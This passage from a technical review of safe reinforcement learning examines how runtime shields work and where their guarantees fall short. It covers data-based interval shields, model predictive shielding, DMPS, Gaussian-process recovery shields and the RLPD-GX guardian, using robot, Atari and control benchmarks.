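The theorem also limits only the risk of the safest continuation, which the learned policy may not choose. Suppose the robot can also pace along the edge, which makes it fall 5% of the time and otherwise leaves it at the edge. Pacing once and then creeping to the door has a risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%, so a 10% threshold allows pacing. The same calculation allows it again at the next step. A policy that paces 20 times has a 64% chance of falling, even though the shield uses the exact probabilities. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore past risk to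 keep the calculation manageable. SOOPER's budget check has a similar gap.

They tested SPIBB and a second method, DUIPI, with and without shields on four simulated problems, with 1,000 runs per experiment. Three were small: randomly generated problems, a boat near a waterfall and a grid with holes in the ice. The fourth was a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states. The shielded methods did better on average when data were scarce, and the unshielded ones mostly caught up as the datasets grew.

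The gains were larger in the worst runs. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs earned more than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. In the ice environment, neither shielded nor unshielded policies reached the goal when the datasets were small, but the shielded policies avoided the holes while the unshielded ones took unsafe actions.

Two features of the experiments make these gains harder to interpret. The baseline policies chose actions at random at least half the time, so the shield had many bad actions to remove. Galesloot and colleagues also judged safety from the average reward, since only unsafe states gave a negative reward. A negative average shows that a policy can enter unsafe states, but a policy with a positive average may enter them too.

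The statistical guarantee probably contributed little in Pacman. The problem has about 472,000 combinations of state and action, and the total error chance of 10% has to cover all of them. A combination that occurs ten times in the data then has a margin of about 90 percentage points, and reducing that to one point would take about 80,000 observations. With scarce data, the shield must have relied mainly on the list of possible transitions and the κ rule, which are evidently useful but come from the designer.

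### Updating the shield during learning

A shield built from little data can prevent the agent from collecting more. In the example with 100 observations, the robot never takes the short cut, so it gains almost no further experience of the edge and the interval for creeping hardly narrows. As Brorholt and colleagues point out, a robust shield blocks both actions known to be risky and actions for which there is too little data to tell.

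The method starts without data and recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes as the agent learns. To keep exploring, the agent takes a random action in 5% of steps, chosen from all actions, including those the shield blocks. A 100-step episode will therefore almost certainly include a step on which the shield has no effect. This is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real staircase it would reintroduce the random behaviour that the shield is meant to prevent.

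Another possible remedy is an *optimistic* shield, which uses the best case in each interval and blocks an action only once the data show that it is dangerous. In the table, it allows all four actions, including rushing, after 100 observations, so the robot would learn about the edge partly by falling.

However, robust shields are not always the safer choice. On a task where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, the agent found an imperfect route early and visited it often, which narrowed the intervals there. The shield then kept the agent on that route, although a less familiar one might have been safer.

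The cost of caution was clearest on a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well:

| Shield | Reward of the final policy | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 99.2% |
| Calculated from the true probabilities | 19.9 | 4.5% |
| Updated from data | 8.3 | about 4% |

The last two shields were about equally safe, but estimating the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half. Brorholt and colleagues also found that intervals with a statistical guarantee, built like those of Galesloot and colleagues, sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. Their default method produces narrower intervals but has no such guarantee for a finite amount of data.

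These shields look ahead only a fixed number of steps. In one task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, both 100 steps long. Under the final policy, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe when the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, and none were when it looked ahead 100. The shield has to look far enough ahead to reach any possible danger. The safety critics whose discounting made them detect danger too late had a similar problem.

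### Model predictive shielding

A robot with continuous positions and speeds has too many states for such a table. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced *model predictive shielding*, which checks only the state the robot is about to enter. This method needs an accurate simulator, a backup policy and an *invariant set*, a set of states from which the backup policy can keep the robot safe forever. For a wheeled robot, standing still on level floor is one such state.

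At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates the learned policy's proposed action.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches the invariant set without entering an unsafe state first, the real robot carries out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, the real robot carries out the backup policy's action.

Suppose the staircase robot brakes at 1.25 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/2.5 metres to stop from a speed of v. The learned policy proposes an action that would leave the robot 50 centimetres from the stairs at 1 metre per second. Braking from there takes 40 centimetres, so the shield allows the action. The next proposed action would leave the robot 40 centimetres away at 1.1 metres per second. It would then need 48 centimetres to stop, so the shield rejects the action and the robot brakes. It stops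 10 centimetres from the stairs, as calculated in the previous check.

The safety proof follows the same reasoning. The robot starts in the invariant set, and every action it takes leaves the backup a safe way to return there, so it always stays in states from which the backup can return it safely. The proof requires no assumptions about the learned policy, which can be any neural network.

The backup policy does not have to be provably good outside the invariant set. Bastani splits this policy into a simple controller that holds the robot in a stable position and a recovery policy that brings the robot there, and suggests training the recovery policy with reinforcement learning. If the recovery policy is poor, the simulated recoveries fail and the shield rejects more actions, but the robot stays safe. Recovery RL and Failure-Aware RL, by contrast, do not check in advance that the recovery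 will work.

This advantage depends on a perfect simulation. Bastani assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic, and that the robot perceives obstacles accurately. If the real floor is slippery and the robot needs 55 centimetres to stop, the first proposal in the example leads to a fall. Even in simulation, the proof can depend on approximations. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, Bastani calculates the invariant set with polynomial equations. When the dynamics are not polynomial, he approximates them and acknowledges that the guarantee no longer applies.

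### When the backup policy stalls the task

A backup that only brakes can prevent the robot from making progress. Each time the learned policy approaches the stairs too fast, the robot stops, even if it could have steered around them. The policy's training data then contain examples of stopping but none of a better response.

Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the braking action with the first step of a plan. Their method, DMPS, searches for the sequence of n + 1 actions that maximises:

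r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · Q(sₙ, aₙ)

The original backup must be able to save the robot from every state in the plan. Q is the learned policy's estimate of later reward, which lets the planner account for what happens beyond its short horizon. For the staircase robot, the plan might be to slow down and turn left, provided it could brake safely at every point of the turn. If the planner finds no such plan, the robot brakes as before.

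DMPS records each intervention twice, once pairing the rejected proposal with a large penalty and once pairing the planned action with the reward it earned. The learner therefore trains on a safe alternative to the dangerous proposal as well as the penalty for it.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the reward lost during recoveries shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead, but the computation needed for planning also grows exponentially. On 13 benchmarks, DMPS activated the shield 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding and earned 29% more reward. Like Bastani's method, it requires known, deterministic dynamics.

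### Recovery shielding with Gaussian processes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) adapts model predictive shielding to a robot whose dynamics are not fully known. It replaces the perfect simulator with Gaussian processes trained on the robot's experience. The shield checks every action, whereas SafeAPT uses such models to check a whole policy before a trial.

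The backup is a linear controller. It pushes the robot back towards a stable position x₀ with a force that grows with the distance:

u = u₀ − K(x − x₀)

Here u₀ is the action that holds the robot at x₀, and K is a fixed matrix. Because the controller is linear, the shield can calculate how uncertainty spreads over N steps of recovery without simulating thousands of random futures. At each step it obtains an average predicted state μ and a covariance Σ, which together define an ellipsoid of likely states. The proposed action passes if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region and the last one lies inside the invariant set. For a limit on a single measurement i, such as the position, the test is:

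lower limit ≤ μᵢ − z√Σᵢᵢ and μᵢ + z√Σᵢᵢ ≤ upper limit

The number z depends on the risk ε_t allowed for one step, and is about 4.26 for ε_t = 0.00001. If the model predicts that the robot will come within 30 centimetres of the stairs, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the margin is z times the standard deviation, or 21 centimetres, and the action passes. With a standard deviation of 8 centimetres, the margin is 34 centimetres and the robot uses the backup. Checking such a small risk by sampling, with 99% confidence, would take about 460,000 simulated futures per action.

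The safety bound adds up the risks of the individual steps. Over T steps, the probability of staying safe is at least:

1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T)

With ε_t = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is 99%. Goodall and Belardinelli list a bound of 98% for the cart-pole task, but its episodes apparently last 200 steps, which would give 99.8% with the stated ε_t. A bound of 98% over 200 steps corresponds to an ε_t ten times larger.

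The method's choice of z also leaves a gap, because a z of 4.26 limits only the chance of crossing one flat boundary at one moment. With four boundaries and 25 steps of recovery, the combined chance could in principle reach 0.1%, a hundred times the intended limit. It will usually be much lower, because the robot is rarely close to every boundary at every step.

The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

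- **A verified backup.** The robot starts in an invariant set where the linear controller keeps it safe under every possible disturbance.
- **Nearly normal predictions.** The method approximates every predicted distribution with a normal distribution and ignores the difference.
- **Calibrated models and smooth dynamics.** SOOPER's safety theorem makes similar assumptions.

The first requirement is hard to meet for a robot with unknown dynamics, since verifying the backup requires a model. Goodall and Belardinelli derived the backup controller for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, from the simulator's dynamics. The method therefore reduces how much the designer has to know in advance, but still requires a reliable model near the stable position.

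The tests covered ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. The table shows the average reward on five of the tasks. The first three methods had no violations at the end of training. The last column also gives the share of safe episodes for Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits only expected cost.

| Task | Gaussian process shield | Model predictive shielding | DMPS | Constrained Policy Optimization |
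|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5% safe) |
| Cart-pole, target speed | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (98.0% safe) |
| Second obstacle task | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (93.9% safe) |
| Fourth obstacle task | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92.4% safe) |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (97.6% safe) |

The Gaussian process shield matched or beat the older shields on most tasks, even though the older shields had the exact dynamics and faced no noise. The differences on the obstacle tasks are uncertain because results varied widely between runs. DMPS earned far more reward than ordinary model predictive shielding on both obstacle tasks in the same table, which is independent evidence in its favor.

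The agents had a perfect safety record only at the end of training. Early on, while the Gaussian processes were still poorly calibrated, the agents violated the constraints. The published algorithm also starts with a set of random experience, which the models need before they can predict anything. A robot could get this first set from earlier recordings, but Goodall and Belardinelli did not test that.

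On Hopper, the shield intervened at every step because the linear controller was reliable only in a small region, so no proposed action passed the check. The robot earned 1,000 points for staying upright, but none of its behaviour came from the learned policy. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that more complex robots may need richer or learned backup controllers, which would be harder to verify.

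### RLPD-GX and the limits of its proof

The word "provably" can also refer to a proof about learning. *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) introduces RLPD-GX, which learns from recorded data and new experience together. It separates a *learner*, which optimizes reward without constraints, from a *guardian*, which enforces a safety rule. An earlier version of the paper, *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes the method in detail.

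The rule g(s, a) is 1 if action a is allowed in state s and 0 if it is not. When the learner proposes a forbidden action, the guardian replaces it with the nearest allowed one. The value estimates also consider only allowed actions in the next state, so that they match what the agent will be able to do:

new Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[largest Q(s′, a′) among the allowed actions a′]

The theorem states that this update is a *contraction*. If two sets of estimates differ by at most 10 points and γ = 0.99, they differ by at most 9.9 points after one update. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same values from any starting point.

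The RLPD-GX theorem proves that learning converges under the rule, but not that the rule is safe. It would hold even if the rule allowed the robot only to drive off the stairs. A more realistic rule might forbid moves that cross the top step but allow full speed half a metre away. The robot would then obey the rule at every step until it was too late to brake. Preventing this requires calculating what can happen later, as the other shields do, but RLPD-GX takes the rule as given.

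Obeying the rule did not prevent every violation in the experiments, so it did not guarantee safety. In the Atari game Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps with the guardian, compared with 4,156 with the best alternative, a shield based on a classifier.

RLPD-GX, which learns behind the guardian, averaged 3.02 times the human level across 26 Atari games, compared with 2.07 times for RLPD, the method it extends. In a separate test on six games, removing the guardian during training lowered the score on all six. These results support fine-tuning behind a shield as a way to learn efficiently, but game scores are a poor measure of safety.

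### Combining a shield with earlier experience

Prior experience can supply the policy, the shield's model or the backup, and researchers have tested these combinations to different degrees.

| Combination | Methods with a proof about safety | Methods with a learned check |
|---|---|---|
| Shield the pretraining | Galesloot and colleagues, on recorded data | SQRL, in the source environment |
| Learn the shield's model from earlier data | Galesloot and colleagues, for offline learning only; SOOPER, for its world model | Recovery RL and Failure-Aware RL |
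| Let a pretrained policy take over | SOOPER | Recovery RL, Failure-Aware RL and Sim-to-Lab-to-Real |
| Fine-tune behind the shield | SOOPER | SQRL and Failure-Aware RL |

RLPD-GX also fine-tunes behind a shield but fits neither column, since its rule is given in advance and its proof concerns convergence.

The two methods shield pretraining for different reasons. SQRL's agent acts in a simulator, where blocking risky actions gives its critic the right data. In the method of Galesloot and colleagues, the shield keeps dangerous actions out of the policy that the robot will eventually use. It prevents no accidents during training, because the data already exist.

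A natural next step, which Galesloot and colleagues leave to future work, would be to compute a shield from recorded data and then let the agent learn online behind it. Brorholt and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, used the shield during online learning but started it without data. They mention another recent method that collects data first and then trains behind a robust shield. Starting with recordings would narrow the intervals before the first real episode, when a shield without data is least useful.

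Combining a learned recovery policy with model predictive shielding also looks promising. Before the task policy acts, a simulation could check that Recovery RL's policy would bring the system to a verified safe state. Bastani's proof already covers this for known dynamics. With a learned model, the check would be subject to the same calibration errors that caused early violations in Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments.

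### Removing the shield after training

An agent that trains behind a shield may never learn to avoid danger by itself. RLPD-GX is an extreme case, because the guardian stores only the actions it allowed, so the learner's online data never include the outcome of a forbidden action. The policy update can still favour such an action if its estimated value happens to be high, and without the guardian the agent might carry it out.

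Goodall and Belardinelli observed this problem when they monitored progress by regularly running the learned policy without its shield. The policy was still unsafe at the end of training, even though the method ends an imagined run at the first violation and gives no reward after it. The shield prevented all violations at that stage, so the policy was safe only with the shield.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) switched the shield off after an initial period of training, and their agents remained safe. The agents could observe only part of their surroundings, which makes danger harder to recognise without help. The researchers therefore suggest that a shield can guide early learning and then be withdrawn if it is too cautious. They tested this only in simulated environments, and the result does not guarantee that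 another agent would behave the same way.

Penalising the learner during training whenever the shield intervenes, as SAILR and DMPS do, can make removing the shield less risky. DMPS's final policies rarely triggered the shield.

Before removing a shield, an operator can leave it running and count how often it still intervenes. If it never intervenes in 1,000 independent episodes, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3% per episode. That estimate applies only to the conditions in those episodes, so a policy that never triggered the shield may start to trigger it if, for example, someone polishes the floor.
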